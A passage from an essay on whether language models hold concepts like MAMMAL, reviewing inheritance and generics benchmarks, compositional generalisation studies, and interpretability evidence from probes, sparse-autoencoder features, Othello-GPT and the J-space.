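Misra and colleagues then introduced an invented animal: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." In the hardest version they added a rival, so that the text said that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, and the model had to attach flying to the right one. These are the average scores on items about animals:

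| Items | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Real animals | 67.1 |
| Invented animal | 68.9 |
| Invented animal, rival mentioned first | 59.2 |
| Invented animal, rival mentioned just before the conclusion | 47.2 |

Putting an invented word between "robin" and "can fly" didn't make the models less accurate, so they weren't just repeating a stored phrase. But they weren't reliably inheriting properties. When a model got the question about real animals wrong, it still got the invented version right 41 per cent of the time. For example, it would prefer "a penguin can fly" to "a robin can fly", but then correctly favour flight for an invented animal, a "wug", that was described as a robin.

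Scores fell most when the text also mentioned a rival animal. GPT-J, which has six billion weights, scored as low as about 24 per cent, 26 points below chance. Guessing would not produce a score that low, so the model was following a rule, probably that the property belongs to whichever animal the text mentioned last. Among models that write from left to right, the larger ones did worse, and the GPT-3 models also scored below chance on a small sample of these items.

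Misra and colleagues concluded that the models relied on superficial cues, which is fair for the models of the time. To check whether familiarity with words like "wug" had distorted the results, they repeated the test with randomly generated words, and the models made the same choice 80 per cent of the time. They didn't test people, and they say it is an open question whether people would resist the same distraction. They also gave the models no instructions or worked examples, the kind of help that let models match people on nested sentences in Lampinen's experiment.

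### Newer models and changed premises

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) introduced a harder test, in which the model receives facts about invented things one at a time. It tests defeasible reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion by default and withdrawing it if a contrary fact turns up. A program generates a family tree of invented kinds, in which each kind inherits properties from the kinds above it unless some fact blocks them. After each new fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown, and an algorithm computes the correct answer.

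Suppose a model is told that mammals have fur and that daxes and feps are mammals, then asked whether daxes have fur. Its answer should stay the same if it is next told that feps have no fur, but change if it is told that daxes have none. If it then learns that mountain daxes do have fur, its answer should change back only for mountain daxes.

GPT-5.1, running without extended reasoning, correctly answered 93 and 97 per cent of the questions on the easier versions of two kinds of inheritance problem, and 70.5 and 80 per cent on the harder versions. Facts about the wrong branch of the tree made it wrongly change its answer less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model. The tests differ too much from those of 2022 for a direct comparison, but irrelevant animals no longer mislead the better models as they misled GPT-J.

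The newer models had more trouble abandoning an answer. On the inheritance problems, GPT-5.1 was 25 points less accurate when a fact overturned its previous answer than when a fact supported it. On a separate set of problems, which used chains of rules such as "tools are generally made of titanium", it correctly revised a "yes" in only 3.5 per cent of the cases that required it. When asked how the new fact affected the conclusion in problems with the same rules, GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakened" 95 per cent of the time, but it revised the conclusion correctly only 20 per cent of the time.

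These failures don't show that the models lack concepts. Qwen3-32B can run with or without extended reasoning, using the same weights. On the chains of rules, the gap between supporting and overturning facts was 67 points without extended reasoning and under one point with it. So the model could revise its conclusions when it reasoned at length, and its quick answers were a poor measure of what it had learned. Some of the marking is also debatable. When a chain of general rules breaks in the middle, a careful person might answer either "no" or "unknown", but the benchmark accepts only one. Sadhu and colleagues had no human results to compare with the models'.

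### A category that the text never names

The dax prompt gives the model its category. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) controlled part of the models' training data to test whether next-token prediction can lead a model to form a category that nobody has named for it.

They invented eight entities and grouped them like a family tree, in two sets of four, each split into two pairs. Members of a group shared made-up properties, and closer relatives shared more of them. The training text stated only separate facts, in sentences of the form "this thing does that", and never mentioned the groups. Sobotka and colleagues mixed these sentences into the ordinary text on which several partly trained models were continuing their pretraining, where they made up roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens. One entity also got an extra property that the text never gave to its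 closest relative. The researchers then measured how far the model expected the relative, the target, to have that property:

induction advantage = log p(P | target) − average of log p(Cᵢ | target)

Here P is the extra property, and each Cᵢ is a property that the text gave to a single entity outside the target's pair. The result is an average over several wordings of the sentence. With natural logarithms, an advantage of 0.7 means the model gives P about twice the probability of a typical Cᵢ.

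The advantage appeared in both families of models. It disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties, which left nothing in the text to group the entities. The models had therefore learned the grouping from the pattern of facts and used it to extend a fact to an entity that the text had never linked to that fact. Similarly, a person who hears that robins have sesamoid bones will expect sparrows to have them too, but will be far less sure about whales.

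This is some of the best available evidence that predicting tokens can produce more than a store of phrases, because the researchers knew exactly what the text said about every entity. However, they measured a preference rather than correct answers to questions, and the models were small, with at most seven billion weights. The effect faded once the invented facts stopped appearing in training.

Unexpectedly, larger models showed a smaller advantage when given the same amount of text. They memorised the separate facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that this left them little to gain from grouping the facts. A bigger model is therefore not necessarily more likely to answer from a category. MAMMAL may be a favourable case, because ordinary text repeats the shared properties of mammals across thousands of species, giving the category far more support than eight invented entities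 did. The advantage was also larger when models had more pretraining before seeing the invented facts.

### Birds fly, but penguins don't

Most general knowledge about animals comes in generic sentences such as "birds fly", so a model that has MAMMAL must know how far to trust them. A model that treats "birds fly" as "all birds fly" will conclude that penguins fly, while one that treats it as "some birds fly" will have no reason to expect that a bird it hasn't encountered can fly. People interpret generic sentences as something in between. In 2002 the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues told children and adults that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had a made-up property, then asked about a particular bear. From the age of four, people extended the property most readily after "all bears", less readily after "bears", and least after "some bears".

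Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated this with models that take images as well as text. Like Gelman, they first screened their subjects, testing whether each of ten models could recognise animals and objects in pictures and interpret "all" and "some" correctly. Many failed a simple item. When told that there were 20 blocks on a table and that 20 of them were red, they answered that not all of the blocks were red. Only two models, both from the Qwen3-VL family, were nearly perfect throughout the tests of "all" and "some". The main experiment used these two, with 100 kinds of thing that both could identify reliably.

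Both models showed the human order, with and without pictures. Padmanabhan and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity and found that "every bear" grouped with "all bears", and "a bear" with the bare plural "bears", so the difference wasn't only one of wording. They note that they haven't shown that these groupings cause the answers. The evidence comes from only two closely related models, and their degree of confidence may still differ from people's even though the order is the same.

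The sentences people accept also differ in why they are true. Kangaroos have pouches because of the kind of animal they are, whereas birds are kept in cages because people put them there. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada calls the first property principled and the second statistical. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics* (2026) compared models' judgements of such sentences with people's. Every model was sensitive to how common a property is. When the comparison controlled for this and for how strongly having the property indicates membership of the kind, only the largest models still distinguished principled properties from statistical ones.

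Feeding young on milk is a principled property of mammals. A smaller model might accept the sentence about milk only because "mammal" and "milk" often appear together. It would then have no more reason to expect a dax to feed its young on milk than to expect it to live in a zoo. An evaluator could check for this by adding questions about common but accidental properties. For example, "Many mammals in this country are pets" gives little reason to think that a dax is a pet.

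Language models have more trouble with exceptions. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) found evidence that models overgeneralise from generics and sometimes struggle to reason about exceptions. They also report that models may infer properties from generics in illogical ways that resemble people's. In 2011, Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues showed that many adults overgeneralise by accepting "all ducks lay eggs", although drakes don't. People are also more willing to infer that robins have a property shared by all birds than that penguins do, though logically both must have it.

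An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether to mark such answers against logic or against people's answers. People's answers are the fairer standard for deciding whether a model has MAMMAL, because nobody thinks the adults who accepted the sentence about ducks lack the concept of a duck. In a study of real sentences, *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo, Allaway and colleagues (2025) found that generics depend more on context than sentences with words like "all" or "most" do, and that about a fifth of the generics they analysed expressed only weak generalisations. So a test shouldn't assume that every bare plural means "nearly all".

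### From a description to a concept

A prompt can describe a thing without naming its category, so that the model has to work out what the thing is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, using a reverse dictionary task. (They are a different team from the one that compared models' and people's ratings of smell and touch.) The prompt contains a few descriptions, each followed by the right word, and ends with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model has to supply "moon".

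The study concentrated on the base version of Llama 3 70B, which wasn't trained on human ratings of its answers, so such training can't explain the results. After one example, the model gave exactly the expected word for 79.5 per cent of the descriptions of everyday objects. After 24 examples it reached 89.5 per cent, and further examples helped little. It did worse when the words in a description were scrambled, so it was using their order as well as the words themselves.

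In one variation, the examples included the same description the model had to complete, paired with a wrong label such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As the researchers added correct examples about other things, it increasingly gave the right word instead. A program that looked up the description in its prompt would have kept copying the wrong label.

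The definition could still have come from the model's training data, since similar definitions of the moon are all over the web. For the dax test, an evaluator could describe an animal that doesn't exist and ask about its class and its young, because an invented animal has no name that the model could have learned in training.

The more original part of the study examines how the model organises what it infers. For each description, Xu and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it gave the word. They then calculated how similar the recordings were for every pair of things. The result is a kind of map in which, for instance, a moon is nearer to a planet than to a teaspoon. Maps made with different sets of examples were much alike. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the map made with one example scored 0.80 against a map made with 120, and the map made with 24 scored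 0.97.

They then compared the map with human judgements. Their baselines were two older methods: word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, and sense vectors, which give each dictionary sense its own list.

| Comparison with people | Llama 3 70B | Word embeddings | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of how similar two things are (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
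| Choosing the odd one out of three (% agreement) | 52.4 | 43.5 | 49.7 |
| Sorting things into categories that people had assigned (% correct) | 90.6 | 77.9 | 85.1 |

Guessing the odd one out would match people's choices a third of the time, and because people disagree with each other, no method could match them more than about 68 per cent of the time. The model's score was a little over halfway between those figures. Its representations also predicted people's ratings on particular scales, such as how fast or how large an animal is. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 scales, and the median was 0.82. The representations also predicted some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects, mostly in areas that deal with what a thing is rather than its edges and colours.

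The model differed from people most on colour, followed by texture and shape. In the odd-one-out task, it did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Blind and sighted people also differ most about colour, so the gap looks like a real effect of learning from text. It concerns knowledge that matters little for the concept MAMMAL.

Xu and colleagues see the results as support for the view that relations among concepts can be learned from language alone. I think they are right about the relations. Their other main finding is weaker than it looks. Across 67 models, those whose maps were more like Llama 3 70B's did better on a wide range of language and reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.83. But larger models trained on more text do better at nearly everything, which may explain both the better maps and the better scores. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model needn't use these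 representations when it writes ordinary text. The man in Searle's room had the concept MAMMAL but didn't use it in his Chinese answers. Similarly, a model might have a good map of the animals and still answer a particular question from a stock phrase.

### Known words in new structures

Inheriting a property takes one step from one premise. The generality constraint requires more, since a thinker with the concept MAMMAL should be able to use it in any familiar kind of combination. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a closely related point against neural networks. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". A system that builds its thoughts from separate parts according to rules will have this ability automatically, but a network that learns statistical patterns might learn one sentence without the other. They argued that networks either can't explain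 this feature of thought, and so are poor models of the mind, or can explain it only by reproducing an older, symbolic kind of system out of artificial neurons.

The second half of the dilemma doesn't count against a model having concepts, because a model that built a symbol system in training would meet the constraint, whatever one called it. Researchers can test the claim in the first half, but not easily with a chatbot, which has trained on practically every construction in English. They have mostly trained small networks from scratch on artificial collections of sentences, with some combinations deliberately left out. For example, a noun might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test.

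Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures. But in a 2022 study by Yao and Koller, they failed almost completely when the structure was new. After seeing phrases like "on the table" attached only to the object of a sentence, they couldn't handle one attached to the subject. Such a network might cope with "the seal saw the whale in the bay" but fail on "the whale in the bay saw the seal".

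The near-total failure is weaker evidence for Fodor and Pylyshyn than it first looked, because it was partly a failure at an arbitrary notation, which nobody would count as part of understanding the sentences. The benchmark required the networks to translate each sentence into a logical notation with accidental features, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence, and the networks had learned those features. When Wu, Qiu and colleagues removed such features from the training data but kept the meaning, the same kind of network did considerably better on new structures. The improvement doesn't show that networks handle new structures as well as people do.

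In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own rules. In a given language, one made-up word might stand for a red circle and another might mean "do that three times". For each language, the network had to work out the rules from a few examples and apply them to new instructions. After this training, it matched people's accuracy on instructions in languages it hadn't seen, and it made some of the same mistakes people did.

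Critics replied that the success was brittle. According to Millière and Buckner, the critics showed that the network failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, that its success depended on which label was paired with which meaning, and that it couldn't repeat an action more times than it had in training. The last failure is significant because a person who knows what "three times" does will have no difficulty with "five times". The dispute is partly about which standard to apply, since a perfect symbol system makes none of these errors and people make some of them. But people's errors come mostly from habit and inattention, which don't explain the network's limit on repetition.

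These networks are far smaller than a chatbot and trained for one purpose, so the results can't settle whether a current model recombines MAMMAL freely, but they do offer evaluators a control. An evaluator can give the model a sentence with a difficult structure, such as "The mammal that the fish followed has a blue tag", ask which animal has the tag, and then repeat the test with an invented class in place of "mammal". If the model makes mistakes in both versions, the structure is causing them, and they are no evidence against its concept of a mammal. If it fails only with "mammal", the cause is something it has learned about the word. It may, for instance, be assigning the tag to whichever animal people more often tag.

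### Small changes to a task

Critics of language models often slightly change a problem that a model has solved and show that it then fails. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and the irrelevant detail is that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five, apparently because they had learned to use every number in such problems. Scores dropped for all the models tested, by up to 65 per cent.

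Sadhu and colleagues found that merely changing the order of two questions can affect a model's accuracy. They normally asked whether a conclusion still held, and then whether the latest fact had strengthened or weakened it. In that order, one model, Gemma-4-31B, correctly recognised 97 per cent of the weakening facts. When the researchers reversed the order, it recognised only 26 per cent. According to the researchers, answering the yes-or-no question first helped the model answer the other one.

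People's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about, not only on its logical form. The psychologist Peter Wason gave people four cards and a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and asked which cards they would have to turn over to check it. Most people get this wrong, but most get it right when a rule with the same logic says that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that content affects language models in similar ways, and Misra and colleagues cite that work as a reason not to hold models to a standard of perfect reasoning that people don't meet.

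This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a reasoner must be indifferent to content, but it doesn't excuse every failure. Familiar content helps people because it brings relevant knowledge to bear, and nothing comparable happens when a model gives one answer to "Do daxes feed their young milk?" and another to "Is milk what young daxes get from their mothers?" Researchers also need to test whether an alteration is trivial by giving both versions to people. If people fail too, the model's failure is weak evidence about its concepts in particular.

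### One benchmark, fourteen months apart

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When the designers tested the puzzles on people, at least two of them solved each one within two attempts. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

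The early score was good evidence that o3, tested in that way, couldn't find unfamiliar rules in grids. The later score refutes the broader claim that language models as such can't do so, which generalised from the systems of one year. It doesn't show that o3 had the ability all along, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a different model. Qwen3-32B is the better example of a hidden ability, because the same weights failed under one condition and succeeded under another.

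The later pass is harder to interpret. The puzzles used for scoring are not public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But developers had known for more than a year what the puzzles were like, and could train on thousands of similar ones. A high score could come from learning to find rules in general, or from learning something narrower that works for the kinds of rule people put into coloured grids. To distinguish these, a tester could express the same sort of rule in another form, such as rows of invented words, and see how much the score falls.

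The dax test will become less informative in the same way once it is public, because models will train on text that discusses daxes, feps and the trap about breathing air. If a model fails, an evaluator should run the same items again with more room for reasoning before drawing any conclusion about its concepts. If it passes, the evaluator should invent new animals and traps, keep them private, and test it again.

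## Looking inside the model for concepts

Private questions about invented animals test only a model's answers. An evaluator who can run the model can also record its activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a text, and change them during processing. If the model has an internal state that stands for mammals, these recordings should contain it. But almost everything about a text leaves some trace in the activations, so she needs a standard for distinguishing a state that stands for mammals from other traces of the text.

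### Three tests, tried on a whale

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on widely held philosophical accounts to define when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding gives an experiment to test each condition.

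Suppose a model reads "The whale was feeding her young on" and gives "milk" a probability of 0.90 as the next word. To test for information, the evaluator trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. She records the model's activations on many sentences about animals and labels each recording "mammal" or "not mammal". A linear probe then learns to calculate a score:

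score = w · x + b

Here x is one recording, a list of thousands of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight from its own list w, sums the results and adds a constant b to get a score. A positive score counts as "mammal". The list w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score shows how far a recording lies along it.

Goldstein and Levinstein connect probes with an old idea in philosophy, that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. But a good score may reveal more about the probe than about the model. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, points out that the result depends on the choice of probe and dataset as well as on the model. A probe could memorise that "whale" and "bat" go with one label and "trout" with the other. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking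 for this by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe learns them almost as well, its success with "mammal" means little. The evaluator should also test the probe on animals missing from its training set and choose the non-mammals carefully, because if they are all insects, the probe may have found a direction for size.

To test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, the researcher intervenes by changing the activations just enough that the probe can't tell whether the animal is a mammal. She then lets the model finish its calculation. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate a successful result.

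| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's probability that the animal is a mammal | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Probe's probability that it lives in the sea | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Model's probability for "milk" | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Model's probability for "fish" | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Harding uses the probe's uncertainty to measure how much information the change removes. A probability of 0.97 leaves about 0.19 bits of uncertainty, and 0.50 leaves one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Nobody knows how the later layers use the activations, so the uncertainty should rise for every plausible probe. The output also has to get worse in the expected way, with probability moving from "milk" to things that other animals feed their young. Finally, the change must leave other information intact. If it also erased the fact that the animal lives in the sea, the evaluator couldn't tell which loss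 had affected the answer.

If the probability of "milk" had stayed at 0.90, the model would probably have produced the word in another way, such as from a stock phrase about whales and milk. The model would have had the information about mammals without using it, just as the English-speaking man has the concept MAMMAL but doesn't use it when he copies Chinese characters.

The test for error needs a sentence that the model gets wrong. Suppose it writes that a whale shark, which is a fish, feeds its young on milk. If the probe classes the whale shark as a mammal, the evaluator shifts the activations until the probe gives "not a mammal", without changing anything else. If the model then stops writing about milk, the misclassification explains the mistake; otherwise the mistake has some other cause.

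*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out this third condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for a representation need not require the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task, which makes the result less general. This second objection is a good reason to test a state on several tasks, since one that matters for questions about milk but not for questions about breathing or classification would be too narrow to be MAMMAL. But the error test is still useful in practice, because a coincidental correlation that a probe picks up is unlikely to both explain the model's mistakes and make them disappear.

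Harding sets the grounding problem aside. A state could pass all three tests whether its proper function concerned mammals or only the things that texts call mammals.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude

A probe finds only a property that somebody thought to look for. Researchers can also search for features without naming the property first. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to one entity or property. Features are hard to find because a model seems to store more of them than a layer has neurons. Their directions overlap, so each neuron takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates them. It learns a very large set of directions and describes each recorded set of activations as a combination of them, with a penalty that keeps the number used small. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it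 most strongly.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss the best known, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was sensitive, because it activated for many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it. It was also specific, because only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it most strongly, though similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks might activate it weakly.

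The researchers then amplified the feature, and Claude brought conversations on any subject back to the bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," instead of describing itself as an artificial intelligence without one.

This clearly meets Harding's condition about information. It is weaker evidence of use, because the feature never reaches ten times its maximum in ordinary operation, and the model's response at that level may reveal little about how it normally uses the feature. A better test would reduce the feature in ordinary sentences about the bridge and check whether the model could no longer recall facts about the bridge but could still recall facts about other things.

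Beckmann and Queloz think Claude misapplied a concept when it described itself, and they take this as a sign that the feature can be wrong. But researchers caused that error by intervening on the model, whereas Harding's test concerns errors the model makes without intervention.

The bridge is also a single object, not a kind like MAMMAL. Templeton and colleagues did find features for broader categories, including one for transit infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Beckmann and Queloz give "mammal" as an example of what a feature could stand for and describe how a "cat" feature might activate it, but they are illustrating the mechanism, not reporting a measurement.

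### One feature for several languages

If "mammal" and "mammifère" express the same concept, a feature for that concept should respond to both. Tarng and colleagues reported in 2025 that a feature for eyes responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to code that draws eyes, although these inputs have almost no characters in common.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did a more thorough study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same year. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features contributed to the answer. The features for smallness and for oppositeness were largely the same in all three languages, and other features determined the language of the reply. When the researchers replaced the features for oppositeness with one for synonyms, the model gave a word meaning "little" instead of "large". The proportion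 of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model represents a concept similarly across languages. They recorded the model's activations for the same word in several languages, averaged them, and inserted the average while the model was translating something else. The model translated the inserted word, and did so better than when the activations came from one language. The average would probably be useless if the model represented the concept in an unrelated way in each language.

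These results are strong evidence against the view that a model only strings together familiar words, but they don't show that its features are about things rather than about what texts in many languages have in common. Chinese provides a test for MAMMAL because its everyday word for "whale" contains the character for "fish". If the mammal direction is as active for that word as for the English word "whale", the model isn't relying on the spelling.

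### From "animal" to "mammal"

MAMMAL also belongs to a hierarchy, below ANIMAL and above WHALE. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) looked for such hierarchies in Gemma and Llama 3, two openly available families of models. They estimated vectors for more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Their theory predicts a relation between a category and the one above it:

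v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

The step from "animal" to "mammal" should be at right angles to the vector for "animal". Moving along it changes which animals the model is likely to mention without changing how likely it is to mention animals at all. The measurements closely fitted this prediction.

The pattern can't show that the model itself arranged the words into a hierarchy because, as Golechha and colleagues objected, the same geometry appears with random vectors. If every animal word is assigned a random list of numbers in a space with thousands of dimensions, any two of these lists will be almost at right angles. Let "animal" be the average for all the animal words and "mammal" the average for the mammal words. Because the second group lies inside the first, the two averages will satisfy the equation almost exactly, even though the lists contain no information about zoology.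 An intervention would be more convincing, such as showing that moving the model's representation of an unfamiliar animal along the mammal direction changes what the model infers about the animal's young.

### A board game and a sum

Beckmann and Queloz arrange findings like these into three tiers of understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of one entity or property through a single feature, and connects that feature to others that help define it.
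- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects features into facts about how things happen to be, and keeps them up to date.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many memorised facts with a compact method that generates them.

On this scheme, the first tier would include a feature for mammals and a link from whales to that feature, because being a mammal is part of what defines a whale. The second tier would include links that record facts that could have been otherwise, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept the findings but reject the word "understanding", because the scheme assumes that the right internal connections are enough for understanding.

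The best evidence for the second tier comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained it to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. A player flips any line of the opponent's discs that she traps between two of her own, so a record of the moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. The model still almost always produced legal moves, even in a large set of games that the researchers had kept out of its training.

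Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly, but more complicated ones got as few as 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. Nanda and colleagues then labelled pieces "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, and linear probes became almost perfectly accurate. Both teams also changed the board recorded in the activations. The model then made moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which is what Harding's test for use requires.

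In 2024, Lin and colleagues (not the Lin who criticised the parrot phrase) examined how the model computes who holds each square. Their best guess was a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the model towards classifying B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, but other rules then usually outweigh it in later layers. Some neurons respond mainly to how long the game has lasted, which helps because edge squares are more often legal moves late in the game.

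This finding is about how the model calculates the board, and the interventions still show that it uses the result. The model has only eight layers and a game can last sixty moves, so it can't replay the moves in sequence within a single prediction. Applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best method available. A state that stands for mammals could likewise depend on hundreds of cues, such as fur, milk and familiar names. People also recognise animals by cues. But rules of this kind can fail on cases unlike the training data, so an evaluator who finds a mammal state still has to test it on animals with misleading cues.

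Nanda and colleagues also found that Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler cues were enough by then. A language model might similarly have a state that represents mammals but use it only when simpler cues aren't enough.

The third tier has its clearest example in arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. At first it only memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get new sums right as well. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle, with 113 steps to a full circle, and to combine angles with the rules of trigonometry:

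cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

So training a network to predict can produce a general method where a table of answers would once have been enough. But the network learned the method only when training also penalised large weights, and the task has an exact rule. No formula separates mammals from other animals, so the example provides little evidence about whether a model could reach the third tier with MAMMAL.

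### Keeping track of what goes with what

To understand "The mammal has a blue tag and the fish has a red one," a model needs more than a feature for mammals and another for blue tags. It must also record which tag goes with which animal. Cognitive scientists call this variable binding, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against neural networks was partly about it.

Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on short programs with lines like "a = 3", "b = a" and "c = b", mixed with irrelevant chains. The network had to give the value of one variable, which could take four steps to find. It began by guessing numbers, then learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally followed the chains correctly. Interventions on the network's activations showed that it used them as a memory with separate places, and that attention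 carried each value from one place to the next.

In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt found a form of binding in general-purpose models. When a text says where each of two people lives, the models mark each person and the matching place with a shared tag, a vector added to both. When the researchers swapped the two people's tags, the models matched each person with the other's home. The tags worked much the same way whichever people and places the text named.

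This is better evidence on the generality constraint than a list of grammatical sentences, because it shows a mechanism that keeps the parts separate and joins them in new ways. It also counters the claim that a neural network can't bind variables unless its designers build that in. It doesn't settle how well binding works in long or complicated sentences, and neither study tested whether "mammal" keeps its usual consequences in every combination.

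### What the model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from how a small change in a middle layer affects the last layer:

J = average of (change in last layer ÷ change in middle layer)

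The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts and over later positions in each text. They then use J to turn a recording from the middle layer into a ranked list of words that the recording tends to make the model produce across many contexts. The averaging picks out words the model could produce about its current state, including words that never appear in its reply. They call the part of the activations that combines a few of these word directions the J-space.

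States in the J-space have the flexibility that a concept needs. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The method also lets researchers swap the strengths of two word directions and leave the rest of the activations alone. An evaluator could swap "whale" and "shark" and check whether the model's answers about breathing, milk and body temperature all change. If only one changed, the model would probably be using separate associations.

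When the J-space was suppressed, Claude still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is the more troubling result for anyone who judges a model by its fluency, because it suggests that a model could write a simple fact such as "Whales are mammals" without using its most flexible states, even if one of those states stands for mammals.

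The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, unless researchers extend it. Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the J-space, so failing to find "mammal" there wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept. Anthropic studied its own models, but results for open models are also available, so others can check the method.

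### Directions that were not what they seemed

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell whether a model was reading a true sentence or a false one, and the probes did well on topics they had not been trained on. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested such probes on sentences containing "not". A probe trained on sentences like "Whales are mammals" should recognise that "Whales are not fish" is also true, but the probes often did no better than chance on the sentences with "not".

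One explanation is that the probes had found something that goes with truth in simple sentences, such as words that often occur together. "Whales" and "mammals" are often paired in text, but the false sentence "Whales are not mammals" contains the same pairing. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found a more specific cause. The models they studied had one direction for truth in general and another that separated true from false sentences but reversed when the sentence contained a negation. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" mixes the two directions. Probes trained on sentences with and without negation worked on both kinds.

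So the early failure was largely due to researchers' poor choice of examples. It still overturned the first interpretation. A mammal probe could go wrong in the same way, so its test sentences should include "The animal is not a mammal" and sentences that mention mammals while describing a fish.

Another mismatch concerns typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are usually quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues compared language models with classic data on how people sort 1,049 items into 34 categories. Groups formed from the models' embeddings matched the human categories well above chance. But the distance between the embeddings of an item and its category's name was only modestly related to how typical people thought the item was.

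The study used the embeddings at the start of the model, before any layer has taken context into account. The activations that Xu's team recorded later in Llama 3 70B agreed much better with human similarity ratings than fixed word embeddings did. Part of the typicality gap may therefore come from measuring the initial embeddings rather than later activations.

Even a real gap would count mainly against the model's conception of birds or mammals. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though they know that a number is either odd or not. A model could have the concept MAMMAL and still disagree with most people about whether a dog is a better example than a whale.

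### Whose concept is it?

Researchers label a feature after looking at a sample of texts that activate it. "Transit infrastructure" is a reasonable name for a feature that responds to trains and ferries, but this one also responds to wormholes, which the name wouldn't normally cover. The label might be too narrow, or the model might have a category, for which English has no ordinary word, of ways through or across things. In Othello-GPT, a simpler case, researchers first looked for black and white because people describe the board that way. They found the linear structure only when they tried "mine" and "yours".

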